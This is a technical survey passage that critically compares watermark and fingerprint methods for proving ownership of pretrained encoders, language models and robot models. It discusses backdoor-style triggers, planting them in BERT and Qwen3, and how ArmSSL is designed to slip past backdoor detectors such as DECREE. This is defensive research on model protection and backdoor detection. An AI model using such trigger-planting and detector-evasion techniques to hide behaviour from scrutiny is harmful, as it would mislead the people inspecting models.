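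where e(xᵢ with p) stands for the features of picture xᵢ once the pattern p is on it. The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way, so the loss is lowest when all the stamped pictures do. Their features may still differ in length, but that rarely matters. Doubling φ* doubles every w_c·φ*, so it can change the winning class only through the biases b_c.

An encoder could learn to let the pattern override the content of one kind of picture and fail on another. Lv and colleagues therefore stamp the pattern on 8,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, STL-10, ImageNet and the German traffic signs (GTSRB). The idea is that if the pattern overrides the content of both photographs and traffic signs, it should also override pictures the encoder has never seen. In each test, they leave out the dataset the thief will use. This is a good precaution for traffic signs but a weak one for CIFAR-10 and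 STL-10, because those two share nine of their ten classes and one stays in the mixture when the other is left out.

The ownership test uses only labels:

1. The owner works out what the suspect model is for and collects several sets of ordinary inputs, each with 30 inputs per class.
2. The owner adds the pattern to another such set.
3. For each set, the owner computes the Shannon entropy of the answers, H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the share of inputs that received label i. The entropy is high when the labels are evenly spread and zero when they are all the same.
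4. The owner compares the stamped set with the rest:

index = (median entropy − entropy of the stamped set) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance of an entropy from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the entropies follow a normal distribution. An index above 3 counts as proof of ownership.

### Ten classes and two

Suppose the thief's classifier has ten classes, so each set has 300 pictures. Perfectly even answers would have an entropy of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32. Six ordinary sets come out at 3.26, 3.28, 3.29, 3.30, 3.31 and 3.31. In the stamped set, 85% of the pictures get one label and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, which gives

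H = −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ (0.15/9) ≈ 1.09

The median of all seven entropies is 3.29 and the MAD is 0.02, so the index is 2.20 / (1.4826 × 0.02) ≈ 74.

The threshold of 3 is much easier to reach than this suggests. If a quarter of the stamped pictures got one label and the rest were evenly spread, the entropy would be 3.19 and the index 3.4. An unmarked model could produce this result if the square happened to look like part of an object. The test compares stamped and ordinary inputs on the same model, so it can show that the pattern has an effect, but only experiments on unmarked models can show that the effect comes from the watermark.

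Agreement between labels is weaker evidence when a classifier has only two classes. If an unrelated model labelled five stamped inputs independently, with all classes equally likely, the five labels would all agree with probability (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000, for ten classes and (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, for two. The owner could make up for this by sending 15 inputs instead of five, but more inputs don't help if the pattern itself affects the model's labels. The pattern can only push a two-class model towards one class or the other, so an unrelated film-review classifier that treats an odd string of letters as slightly negative will already show some agreement.

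The index can hide this weakness, because entropy hardly changes near an even split. A 50–50 split has an entropy of 1, and a 45–55 split has 0.993. Suppose a review classifier gives 27, 28, 30, 31, 32 and 34 positive answers on six ordinary sets of 60 reviews, and 36 on the stamped set. The stamped set has only two more positive answers than one of the ordinary sets, but its index is 5.4.

Lv and colleagues equate an index above 3 with a probability of at least 99.7% that the stamped set is an outlier, which would require the entropies to be normally distributed. Their results on text are a reason for caution. They marked BERT, a widely used language encoder, with the string "bbb". On two tasks with two classes, the index was 63.4 for identifying paraphrases (MRPC) and 55.3 for identifying positive film reviews (IMDB). On SNLI, which has three classes, it was 16.2. If the index measured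 the strength of the evidence, one would expect it to be higher with three classes than with two. The watermark did have an effect, since the unmarked BERT classifiers scored at most 1.2.

### SSL-WM with frozen and retrained encoders

Lv and colleagues mostly froze the image encoders and trained only a new classifier. They repeated the test on two of the five image encoders with every layer retrained, and they always retrained all of BERT.

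| Encoder | New tasks | Index with the encoder frozen | Index with every layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10, STL-10, CINIC-10, GTSRB | 22.2 to 99.5 | 34.1 to 480.5 |
| MoCo v2 | the same four | 27.3 to 99.5 | not tested |
| BYOL | the same four | 3.7 to 32.5 | not tested |
| BiGAN | the same four | 3.7 to 27.1 | not tested |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB | 4.2 to 57.1 | 21.5 to 100.7 |
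| BERT | SNLI, MRPC, IMDB | not tested | 16.2 to 63.4 |

MoCo v2 and BYOL are methods similar to SimCLR, BiGAN learns features by generating pictures, and CLIP is OpenAI's encoder trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The right-hand column shows the more realistic test. On traffic signs, retraining raised the SimCLR model's accuracy from 64.3% to 98.0% and the CLIP model's from 26.5% to 93.1%.

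The SimCLR index on traffic signs rose from 53 to 481 after retraining, which is better explained by a more accurate classifier than by a stronger watermark. When a model is right 98% of the time, its answers on balanced sets are spread almost evenly across the classes, so their entropies barely vary and the MAD is tiny. The largest possible drop in entropy with 43 classes is log₂ 43 ≈ 5.43, so an index of 481 requires a MAD below 0.008. The result shows that the stamped pictures still stood out after full retraining, but not whether the classifier's answers to them agreed more or less than before.

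Jiang and colleagues reran SSL-WM four years later while developing their own watermark, ArmSSL, and confirmed the main effect. On every task they tried, classifiers built on the marked encoder put more than 85% of stamped pictures in one class. When the encoder was unmarked, the most common class received 10% to 15% of them. The marked models had indices from 17.6 to 31.4.

In the rerun, unmarked models scored between 1.7 and 4.5, whereas none scored above 1.2 in Lv and colleagues' original paper. A threshold of 3 would therefore wrongly flag some unmarked models. Raising it to 5 would avoid this, but would also miss three of the 22 marked models in the original paper, which had frozen encoders and scored 3.7, 3.7 and 4.2. The rerun supports SSL-WM's claim that the pattern carries over to new classifiers, but undermines its claim that one threshold suits every task.

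### Counting how many labels change

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning*, had already proposed a simpler test, in which the owner sends each picture with and without the pattern and counts how often the label changes. To make it change, they fine-tune a finished encoder f into a marked version f′ by minimising

average cos(f(x), f′(x with p)) − η × average cos(f(x), f′(x))

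The first term pushes the features of a stamped picture away from those the original encoder gave the plain picture. The second keeps the features of plain pictures where they were. The formula does not require the features of stamped pictures to cluster, but Jiang and colleagues report that they do, and that classifiers consistently give these pictures the same label.

The measurements are consistent with every stamped picture being assigned to the same class. If K classes are equally common, this changes a share 1 − 1/K of the labels. For ten classes that is 90%, and Wu and colleagues measured 91.8% and 90.5% on STL-10 with their two encoders. They did not test a two-class task, where only 50% of the labels would change because half the pictures would already have the label given to stamped pictures.

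The paper reports tests of a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a MoCo v2 encoder trained on ImageNet, both transferred to STL-10, traffic signs and the house-number digits of SVHN. Adding the watermark pattern to images changed 80% to 94% of the predicted labels when the encoder carried the watermark and 5% to 55% when it did not. In a separate comparison, the pattern changed 84% to 94% of the labels when only the new layers were trained and 82% to 87% when every layer was updated. The paper doesn't name the encoder used in that comparison. The figures for training only the new layers match the SimCLR results on one dataset and the MoCo v2 results on the other two, so the comparison may mix encoders, and small differences in it mean little.

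Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reverse the test in *AWEncoder*, treating unchanged labels as evidence of the watermark. They first compute a faint disturbance that pulls the features of any picture towards those of a secret key image, here a photograph of a plane. They then train the encoder to give the same features with and without this disturbance. When the disturbance is added to pictures, few labels change in a classifier built on the marked encoder, while most change in one built on an ordinary encoder.

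They also reran Wu and colleagues' method with the same encoders and tasks, which provides an independent check of that method and a direct comparison with it. The tasks were STL-10, traffic signs and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each range covers a SimCLR and a MoCo v2 encoder on all three tasks.

| Share of labels that change | Unmarked encoder | Marked encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method, new classifier only | 14% to 32% | 82% to 92% |
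| Wu and colleagues' method, every layer retrained | 16% to 30% | 42% to 62% |
| AWEncoder, new classifier only | 68% to 86% | 4% to 11% |
| AWEncoder, every layer retrained | 60% to 66% | 18% to 24% |

The rerun confirms Wu and colleagues' results when the thief trains only a new classifier. After full retraining on the new task, their watermark was far weaker than they had reported. It remained visible in every case, but no single threshold would work for all tasks, because a retrained model with the watermark changed 42% of its labels on STL-10, while one of Wu and colleagues' unmarked models changed 55% on house numbers. The owner would need to train unmarked models on the thief's particular task to learn what is normal for it.

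AWEncoder kept a wider gap in this comparison, though with MoCo v2 on the ImageNet classes the two methods were almost equal after retraining. The only evidence for AWEncoder comes from its own paper, and neither Lv and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested it. The control is also weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues computed the disturbance to disrupt one unmarked encoder, and the "clean" encoder in their tables appears to be that same one. The disturbance might not affect an encoder trained independently of the owner's, and the test would then wrongly identify that encoder as stolen. A disturbance computed from a different unmarked encoder did change 60% to 67% of the labels on traffic signs, so such disturbances can carry over from one encoder to another. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the owner's disturbance on independent encoders.

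An examiner can also run this kind of test without planting anything. In the fingerprinting method from *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021), the examiner takes an ordinary picture and constructs a second one that has similar features according to the candidate encoder. The examiner then checks whether the suspect classifier gives both pictures the same label, whatever that label is. Lv and colleagues object that anyone with a copy of the encoder can construct such pairs. Matching labels therefore suggest which encoder a classifier was built on, but not who rightfully owns that encoder.

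They found a similar weakness in Wu and colleagues' watermark. An adversary could compute a new pattern from the marked encoder that changed 92.3% of the labels, compared with 89.0% for the real pattern. Their remedy, which resembles NeuralMark's, is to derive the pattern from a hash of the owner's name and a secret key.

### Why ArmSSL scatters its stamped pictures

Sending all stamped pictures to one class makes the test simple, but it is also what a backdoor does. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants to control a model's answers. Researchers have built backdoor detectors, and a thief can run them on a stolen encoder.

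Jiang and colleagues therefore want each stamped picture to differ from its own original without resembling the other stamped pictures. They stamp copies of pictures from a single cluster and fine-tune the encoder with four goals:

- The features of each stamped copy should be at right angles to those of its original, which means minimising the average of |cos(e(x), e(x with p))|.
- Each group of stamped copies should move towards the centre of a different cluster, so that the copies end up spread among ordinary pictures of other kinds.
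- The stamped copies as a whole should be distributed like ordinary pictures. To measure this, the method projects both sets of features onto many random lines, sorts the positions along each line and compares the two sorted lists.
- Plain pictures should keep the features they had before.

The first goal conflicts with the second and third, so training starts with the first and last goals and adds the others later. The conflict is only partial, because pictures from different clusters already have fairly dissimilar features. Moving a stamped copy into another cluster therefore brings its features most of the way to a right angle.

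A classifier built on this encoder might call one stamped bird a truck and another a ship. Counting the most common label would reveal little, so the owner compares each picture with its own stamped copy. If dᵢ is the fall in the classifier's confidence for pair i, the test asks whether the average fall d̄ exceeds a margin τ:

t = (d̄ − τ) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the falls and n is the number of pairs. The margin τ, 0.15 or 0.2 depending on the training data, allows for the ordinary effect of a square on an unmarked model. The owner claims the model if the p-value, the probability of a t at least this large when the true average fall is no more than τ, is at most 0.05. The paper also describes the test as comparing the distance between the two full lists of confidences, so anyone repeating it would first have to choose between the fall and this distance.

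The test by Jiang and colleagues needs the service's confidence scores. They report no version for a service that returns only the name of the winning class, so a thief could block the test by returning less information. The methods of Lv and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues can all work with such a service. The owner doesn't need pictures from the thief's field for Jiang and colleagues' test, because it uses pairs from the encoder's own training data. However, the service might reject those pictures as irrelevant if, for example, it classifies traffic signs and the pictures show birds.

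A picture and its stamped copy can have features at right angles to each other and still get the same confidence from a classifier. Suppose the picture has the features (2, 0) and the stamped copy (0, 1), and a two-class head decides by adding the first feature to twice the second. Both score 2, so the head gives them the same confidence. With ten classes there are nine independent differences between scores, and they are much less likely to all match. The smallest task in the paper has ten classes, so the method's performance with two is unknown.

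### ArmSSL's p-values and its unmarked encoders

Jiang and colleagues used four training methods: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam (another relative of SimCLR). They also tried DINOv2, a vision foundation model. Each number below is the weakest result in its group. The retraining column covers only SimCLR encoders.

| Encoder trained on | Training methods | New tasks | Largest p-value, encoder frozen | Largest p-value, every layer retrained |
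|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | all four | CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, STL-10, GTSRB | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Imagenette | SimCLR, BYOL | Imagenette, CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | not reported |
| ImageNet | SimCLR, MoCo v2, SimSiam | Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN, GTSRB | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

These numbers make the effect look larger than it is. With 200 pairs, a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ corresponds to t ≈ 9, so the average fall exceeds the margin by 9/√200 ≈ 0.64 standard deviations. If the falls had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average would be about 0.34. That would be a clear shift, but individual pairs would vary a great deal.

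The p-value also depends on how many pairs the owner sends. For a CIFAR-10 classifier built on an encoder trained on Imagenette, the same watermark gave a p-value of 0.018 with 20 pairs, 10⁻⁸ with 100 and 6 × 10⁻²⁷ with 500. A tiny p-value makes it almost certain that the pattern lowers confidence by more than the margin, but it isn't the probability that an accusation is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues trained 64 unmarked SimCLR encoders with the same architecture as the marked one. Some used different training data, some different settings, some both, and some were fresh runs with the same data and settings. The average p-values of the classifiers built on them were between 0.98 and 1.00, and the test flagged none of them. This is a better control than those used for other encoder watermarks, particularly because it includes encoders trained on the owner's own data. Still, with no false alarms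 among 64 encoders, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, and all 64 shared one training method.

The survival of the ArmSSL watermark after retraining is weak evidence of durability, because the encoder had probably changed little. When Jiang and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 encoder on traffic signs, accuracy rose only from 76.4% to 78.1%. Lv and colleagues reached 98.0% with the same kind of network, training method and pair of datasets.

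The ImageNet encoder was a much better test. Retraining raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 93.5% on traffic signs and from 66.1% to 95.6% on house numbers. It also weakened the watermark signal but left it easy to detect. The p-value went from 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰ with the encoder frozen to 10⁻⁴⁴ after retraining on traffic signs, and from 9 × 10⁻⁷³ to 4 × 10⁻³³ on house numbers. All these results come from ArmSSL's own developers, who published them in April 2026. No outside group has yet rerun the tests, which is how the false alarms in SSL-WM were found.

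### What backdoor detectors notice

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, explain why an encoder that gives all stamped pictures similar embeddings stands out. In a backdoored encoder, pictures carrying the trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. Their detector, DECREE, searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for unrelated pictures. An ordinary encoder shouldn't have such a pattern, but SSL-WM's watermark loss is designed to create one.

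Lv and colleagues tested their watermark against several detectors, but not DECREE, and concluded that it was well hidden. Most of these detectors examine a finished classifier or its inputs, and Feng and colleagues show that this can miss a backdoor in the encoder. They planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one. Two standard scanners detected it in a digit classifier, but not in classifiers for STL-10 or traffic signs built on the same encoder.

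When Jiang and colleagues ran DECREE on SSL-WM encoders, it flagged all of them with very few false alarms. A detector that looks for one suspiciously dominant class in a finished classifier also flagged all the SSL-WM models. Neither detector did much better than guessing on ArmSSL, as expected from its design, because ArmSSL's stamped pictures neither cluster together nor share a label.

Both detectors look for crowding or its consequences, so these results don't show that ArmSSL is undetectable in general. In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) look for a mismatch between a picture and its features. They train a second network to rebuild pictures from their features and a few visible patches, and flag a picture if the reconstruction looks very different. They designed the method for triggers whose features blend in with those of ordinary pictures. ArmSSL gives a stamped bird the features of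 some other kind of picture, a mismatch this method should detect. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) covers more and more of a picture and checks for a sudden jump in its features, which could happen once the pattern is hidden. Jiang and colleagues didn't test ArmSSL against either method. A thief who could spot stamped pictures as they arrived could refuse to answer them, and the owner's test would fail even with the watermark intact.

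## Do watermarks last in large pretrained models adapted to many tasks?

A foundation model is a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks. One company may use DINOv2 to sort product photographs while another uses it to outline food on a plate, so DINOv2's owner can't tie a watermark to any one task's answers. The encoder watermarks discussed above address this by looking for patterns in a classifier's labels. Four methods published since October 2025 instead put signals into the suspect model or read values inside it. They require more access, but some can test a model that returns no class labels.

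### Sending a message through a vision model

Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ActiveMark*, treat the later part of a vision model as a channel that carries a message. They write the model as f(x) = q(p(x)), where p stands for the earlier blocks of layers and q for the later ones. The owner chooses 1,000 secret pictures from ImageNet and gives each a random 32-bit message m. Two small networks, a writer and a decoder, then work as follows:

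1. The picture passes through p. The writer takes one channel of the result, combines it with m, and puts its output back in place of that channel.
2. The altered values pass through q, which produces the model's final embedding, the list of features that a head would normally use.
3. The decoder turns this embedding into 32 numbers and reads each as 1 if it is at least 1/2, and as 0 otherwise.

The owner trains q, the writer and the decoder together to reduce

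(distance between the marked and original embeddings) + λ × (difference between m and the decoded message)

The first term keeps the model useful for ordinary work. To test a suspect model, the owner repeats the three steps with the suspect's p and q. The owner supplies the message at every test, whereas Uchida and colleagues store their string in the weights. The test shows whether the decoder can still read the message from q.

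Chistyakova and Pautov place the watermark writer at the block where the model's internal values suddenly become very large, which is block 12 in CLIP and block 18 in DINOv2. In CLIP, 93.8% of the messages sent from block 12 came back without error, while none sent from blocks 1, 2, 10 or 11 did. After the model was trained on segmentation, 98.3% of the messages from block 12 came back with at most four wrong bits. But large values don't fully explain the result, because only 48.3% of the messages sent from block 14 came back intact.

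In *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026), a component placed before the model combines the watermark message with a noisy copy of the input image, and the result passes through the entire model. Training averages the errors over many noisy copies so that the decoder learns to tolerate small disturbances.

The two methods therefore need different access. ActiveMark requires the verifier to replace one channel in the middle of the network and read the final embedding. RandMark requires only the final embedding, so black-box access is enough if the thief rents out the bare encoder, but not once the thief has added a head.

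### Detection after classification and segmentation

In both papers, adapting a model meant retraining every layer for ten epochs. The table shows the share of secret pictures whose messages the decoder recovered from DINOv2 with few enough errors.

| New task | ActiveMark | RandMark |
|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds of product, constant learning rate | 100% | not reported |
| Nine kinds of product, cosine schedule | 99.8% | not reported |
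| 37 pet breeds, linear schedule | 84.2% | not reported |
| Classification, schedule not stated | not reported | 87.0% |
| Food segmentation, over 100 categories | 99.0% | 75.0% |

RandMark's 87.0% may come from the pet task, although the paper attributes it to product photographs. A rival fingerprint, ADV-TRA, scored 2.1% in the same test, which is exactly its score in ActiveMark's pet test. On products, ADV-TRA scored 70.3% and 12.3%. If the 87.0% does come from pets, RandMark and ActiveMark did about equally well on that task.

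ActiveMark did much better than RandMark on food segmentation, possibly because its message passes through only the later blocks and therefore fewer retrained layers. But the two methods also use different training procedures, and nobody has varied only the point where the message enters the model.

The *RandMark* paper also compares its method on CLIP with the watermark from *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), a trigger-set method with the kind of certified guarantee described earlier. The decoder recovered 99% of RandMark's messages after three epochs of segmentation training and 97% after five, while the older watermark scored zero both times. The RandMark model also had a higher segmentation score than the other model after one epoch (0.32 versus 0.14) and after five (0.55 versus 0.46).

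The zeros are hard to interpret because the older watermark is read from whole-image labels, which a segmentation model doesn't give, and Chistyakova and Pautov do not explain how they read it after the change of task. The test may have failed because the old classification head was missing. In the original paper's tests of the older watermark on CIFAR-10, where the classes stayed the same, the white-box version was still visible after 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

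### How often the decoder could accuse the wrong model

If an independent model scrambles the message completely, each decoded bit is right half the time. Chistyakova and Pautov allow five wrong bits out of 32, so the chance that one picture passes is

Σ C(32, j) / 2³², summed from j = 0 to 5, ≈ 0.00006

Out of 1,000 pictures, the expected number that pass is 0.06. Yet both papers set the limit for independent models at 600 pictures and the expected minimum for derived models at 750. The stated error probabilities are 10⁻⁴ for false alarms and 10⁻⁶ for missed copies.

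The limits are so high because the calculation uses the probability that one bit matches instead of the probability that a whole message passes. This is conservative for independent models but not for derived ones. If 80% of the bits match, the papers' formula gives about 800 passing pictures, but with independent errors only 36% of messages would have five or fewer wrong bits, so only about 360 pictures would pass. The stated guarantee against missing a stolen copy therefore doesn't hold. RandMark's segmentation result of 75.0% is also exactly at the 750-picture limit.

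All 1,000 pictures pass through the same suspect model and decoder, so they could succeed or fail together, and neither probability accounts for this. Measurements on real independent models are better evidence. Neither method detected a message in CLIP or in a variant of DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens.

A more important control would be the public DINOv2 model from which the owner started. Someone who adapted that model could easily be falsely accused, especially since training keeps the marked model's embeddings close to the original's. Chistyakova and Pautov count adapted copies of the unmarked model as independent, but they do not report a separate detection rate for them.

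### A second vocabulary for a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings, and passes these vectors to its first layer. *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the owner a second table, with a secret vector for every token. The main experiments use Qwen3-8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 entries. Each entry of a secret vector is drawn at random from −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

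The owner then trains the model on about 51,500 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. Each instruction goes through the model once with the ordinary embeddings and once with the secret ones:

total loss = loss with ordinary embeddings + loss with secret embeddings

The target answer is the same both times. The secret table stays fixed, so the model has to learn to interpret it. The owner releases the model and keeps the table.

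A thief fine-tunes the model using only ordinary embeddings, but the secret ability may survive because ordinary and secret embeddings pass through the same layers. A simplified linear model shows how. Let e be a token's ordinary embedding and s its secret one, and let the matrices B and A represent the early and later layers. The outputs are then ABe and ABs. Training with both embedding tables makes Bs close to Be.

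If fine-tuning changes A to A′, then A′Bs remains close to A′Be, so whatever the model has learned through ordinary embeddings also works through secret ones. A change to B is a greater threat to the watermark. As in Kumar and colleagues' analysis, each training token eᵢ adds a term of the form c eᵢᵀ to B, for some vector c, which changes Bs by c(eᵢ·s). A random secret vector is almost at right angles to any given ordinary one, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so Bs changes very little relative to the length of s. The ordinary features change much more, so the two can diverge.

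The secret ability should therefore last if fine-tuning mostly changes layers where ordinary and secret inputs already produce similar internal values. Measurements by Song and colleagues fit this explanation. The internal values were more similar in deeper layers, and the similarity did not decline during fine-tuning. Song and colleagues leave a theory of when this holds to future work.

### SAME's fixed and semantic tests

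The fixed test resembles a trigger set. During watermarking, the owner adds 20 questions about the model's watermark, encoded only with the secret table, and trains the model to include a special marker in each answer. Later, the owner asks the same questions and counts the answers that contain the marker.

For the semantic test, the owner can write any new question and encode it with the secret table. The score is the share of correct answers for classification tasks and BERTScore for longer answers. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning.

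| Task after fine-tuning | Range for trigger-based baselines | SAME, fixed test | SAME, semantic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive or negative film reviews | 75.9% to 100% | 100% | 68.2% correct |
| AG News, news topics | 97.5% to 100% | 100% | 62.9% correct |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 10.9% to 100% | 100% | 28.0% correct |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 55.1% to 100% | 100% | 56.2% correct |
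| Alpaca, general instructions | 63.2% to 96.8% | 100% | BERTScore 89.8 |
| Dolly, general instructions | 60.0% to 96.6% | 100% | BERTScore 85.6 |
| Mathematics | 85.6% to 98.0% | 100% | BERTScore 81.6 |
| CodeAlpaca, programming | 87.2% to 100% | 100% | BERTScore 88.6 |
| AdvBench, harmful requests | 47.5% to 94.2% | 100% | BERTScore 93.2 |

SAME's 100% scores are evidence that its watermark persists, because Song and colleagues planted it with Alpaca and then fine-tuned the model on each task. They planted the baseline watermarks with data from the task itself and do not describe any fine-tuning afterwards, so a low baseline score may mean that the watermark was never successfully embedded. The comparison does not show that SAME outlasts the baselines, and at least one baseline also scored 100% on each of the four classification tasks.

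The semantic results are less decisive. On MMLU, which offers four choices, 28.0% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guessing is an imperfect baseline, though, because a model that can't read the secret table may produce no valid answer. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned an unmarked Qwen3-8B on SST-2 and gave it secret embeddings, it got 0% right, which makes the marked model's 68.2% strong evidence. They report no such control for MMLU.

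BERTScore can also remain high when an answer makes little sense. When Song and colleagues corrupted 200 of the 4,096 entries in the secret vectors, the score fell only from about 88.6 to 82.7, but the model answered a request for a poem about a sunset with a confused rhyme about roses. The score on mathematics, 81.6, is slightly lower than 82.7. Song and colleagues also don't specify what score an owner needs to claim the model.

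In a longer test, one marked model was fine-tuned on BoolQ, SST-2, Dolly and AG News in turn. Throughout, the quality of its answers to secret and ordinary inputs followed similar trends, with no substantial cumulative decline in the secret ones. But a model can lose the ability to answer secret inputs while still answering ordinary ones. In the published example, after adversarial training, which disturbs the ordinary embeddings in ways chosen to cause errors, the model still gave a relevant, though repetitive, answer to an ordinary question about phones, but it answered the secret version with a remark about the sum of two numbers.

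The owner must be able to feed vectors directly into the suspect model's first layer. A normal text service converts every input with the ordinary embedding table, so a customer cannot send a secret embedding. Even if the owner had this access, a thief could reorder the 4,096 coordinates throughout the network without changing its answers to text, and the owner's secret vectors would no longer match the new order. An owner who could read the suspect model's ordinary table could find the new order by comparing that table with the original. Song and colleagues did not test this.

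### New goals for the same robot arm

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardVLA, a watermark for these models.

The owner hides a six-bit message in the training images as a faint pattern and trains the robot model on them. The owner also trains one reference model on clean images and another on images with different messages. The test does not decode the message. It looks for the traces that training on it left in the model's vision features, using two extra components:

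- A trigger projector, which converts the vision features into inputs for the language part of the model, replaces the suspect's own projector.
- A classifier head replaces the part that produces movements and gives the probability that the model carries the watermark.

The owner trains these components to separate the marked model from the two references. The verifier must be able to access the suspect's vision features, feed new values into its language part, and read the resulting internal values. Sun and colleagues suggest a provider could offer this access without handing over all the weights, but they acknowledge that ordinary queries are not enough.

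Their transfer test used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They planted the watermark in a model trained on LIBERO-10, whose tasks take many steps, and fine-tuned it on LIBERO-Spatial, where the arm picks up a bowl from various positions and puts it on a plate. The success rate rose to nearly 99%, and the average watermark probability stayed close to 100% throughout. The probability also stayed close to 100% when they retrained a watermarked model on clean LIBERO-10 data with one camera view instead of two.

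The model predicted the same seven quantities before and after the change of tasks: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The experiment therefore tests new data and goals, but not a new output head. The simulated robot also stayed the same, so the vision features may not have needed to change much.

Sun and colleagues offer a proof that the watermark survives moderate retraining. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all steps, G the largest gradient, and L the most the classifier's score can change per unit of movement in the weights. If Δ is the gap in score between the marked model and the references, the watermark survives when

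L × G × S < Δ/2

This resembles the margin argument for trigger sets, except that the drift is in the weights rather than the features. But they do not measure L or G, so an owner can't use the proof to work out how much retraining the watermark will survive.

The controls are also limited. The classifier head alone gave a clean model released by other developers a 98% watermark probability, and adding the trigger projector lowered it to 0.01%. The classifier can therefore mistake an unfamiliar model for the owner's, though the projector prevented the error in this case. However, Sun and colleagues set the detection threshold from many measurements of only two reference models, and more trials on those two are weak evidence of how a third would score. They also report no results for a clean model that went through the same transfer from LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Spatial.

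### Different reasons to last, and different gaps

| Method | What the verifier must supply or read | Adaptation tested | Important case not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveMark | Supply one channel in a middle block; read the final embedding | Every layer retrained with a new head, including for segmentation | Only the earlier blocks kept |
| RandMark | Read the final embedding | Every layer retrained with a new head, including for segmentation | Only the earlier blocks kept |
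| SAME | Supply input embeddings; read the answer | Four text tasks in sequence | New output layer or new tokens |
| GuardVLA | Replace the projector; read values from the language part | New tasks for the same simulated arm | A robot with different controls |

ActiveMark and RandMark rely on redundancy. An owner with 1,000 pictures can get a clear result even if many of the messages are lost, provided enough are recovered. Both watermarks were tested with ten epochs of training, a tenth of what several earlier watermark tests used, so longer training could weaken them. ActiveMark also leaves the earlier blocks of the model unmarked, so a thief who built a new product on CLIP's first 11 blocks would take none of the layers trained to carry the message. RandMark trains the whole model, but its decoder is still designed for the original final embedding.

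SAME relies on the thief wanting to keep the model's understanding of language. Its tests did not replace the output layer, because a language model can express a class, a proof or a program as text. If a thief attached a two-class sentiment head, the fixed test would fail because the model could no longer write the marker. The semantic test might still work, since the owner could check whether a review gets the same class through both tables, but with only two classes, agreement would again be weak evidence.

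GuardVLA depends on traces in the vision features that the new robot tasks gave the model little reason to alter. A better experiment would move the model from a simulator to real cameras, or from an arm to a wheeled robot, which needs a different movement head. The classifier head does not use the movement output, so replacing that output would not necessarily disable the ownership test, but the accompanying retraining might erase the traces.

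None of the four helps an owner who can only use the thief's finished product, unless that product returns the bare embedding. Other methods are designed for that situation. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) spreads a statistical signal through all of a model's answers on a chosen subject or in a chosen language, such as French, so the owner does not depend on a few secret questions. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) recovers an identity from answers to ordinary questions and uses an error-correcting code to repair bits damaged by later changes to the model. For robots, *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) considers an owner who can record only the commands that reach the motors. These methods need less access, but they rely on a signal in the outputs, so a thief who replaces text with a class label, or one robot's commands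 with another's, could remove the outputs that carry it.

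## Can a classifier be recognised after it becomes a detector or a segmentation model?

A stolen classifier turned into a detector returns a varying number of boxes, each with a class name and four coordinates. One turned into a segmentation model returns a class for every pixel. Neither returns the single label that most ownership tests check.

Fingerprints, which plant nothing in the model, face the same obstacle as trigger sets. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) defines a fingerprint as an image x* paired with one of K classes, y*, and a stolen model should satisfy model(x*) = y*. If the model outputs three boxes, there is no label to compare with y*. In *ModelDiff*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried a label-matching fingerprint on 144 pairs of related models. They could not run it on the 72 pairs that involved a new task, even though all the models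 were classifiers. *LiteGuard* (2026) can protect classifiers and segmentation models, but Geng and colleagues point out that the suspect model must have the output format the fingerprints were made for.

UniReFP, the fingerprint from Geng and colleagues, requires only the boxes or masks that the suspect model outputs. The owner sends the model groups of pictures and checks whether it detects the same classes in every picture within a group.

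### Making pictures that look alike to one backbone

The owner needs a classifier to work with. If the protected model is a detector or a segmentation model, the owner freezes its backbone and trains a classification head for ten passes, with the classes in each picture's boxes or mask as labels. The rest goes as follows:

1. The owner picks 100 training pictures at random and divides them into ten groups of ten.
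2. For each group, the owner chooses five classes at random and sets a target probability of 0.9 for those classes and 0.1 for all others.
3. The owner adjusts the pixels over 100 rounds to reduce

loss = mismatch with the target + spread of features − spread of answers on independent classifiers + 0.001 × average pixel change

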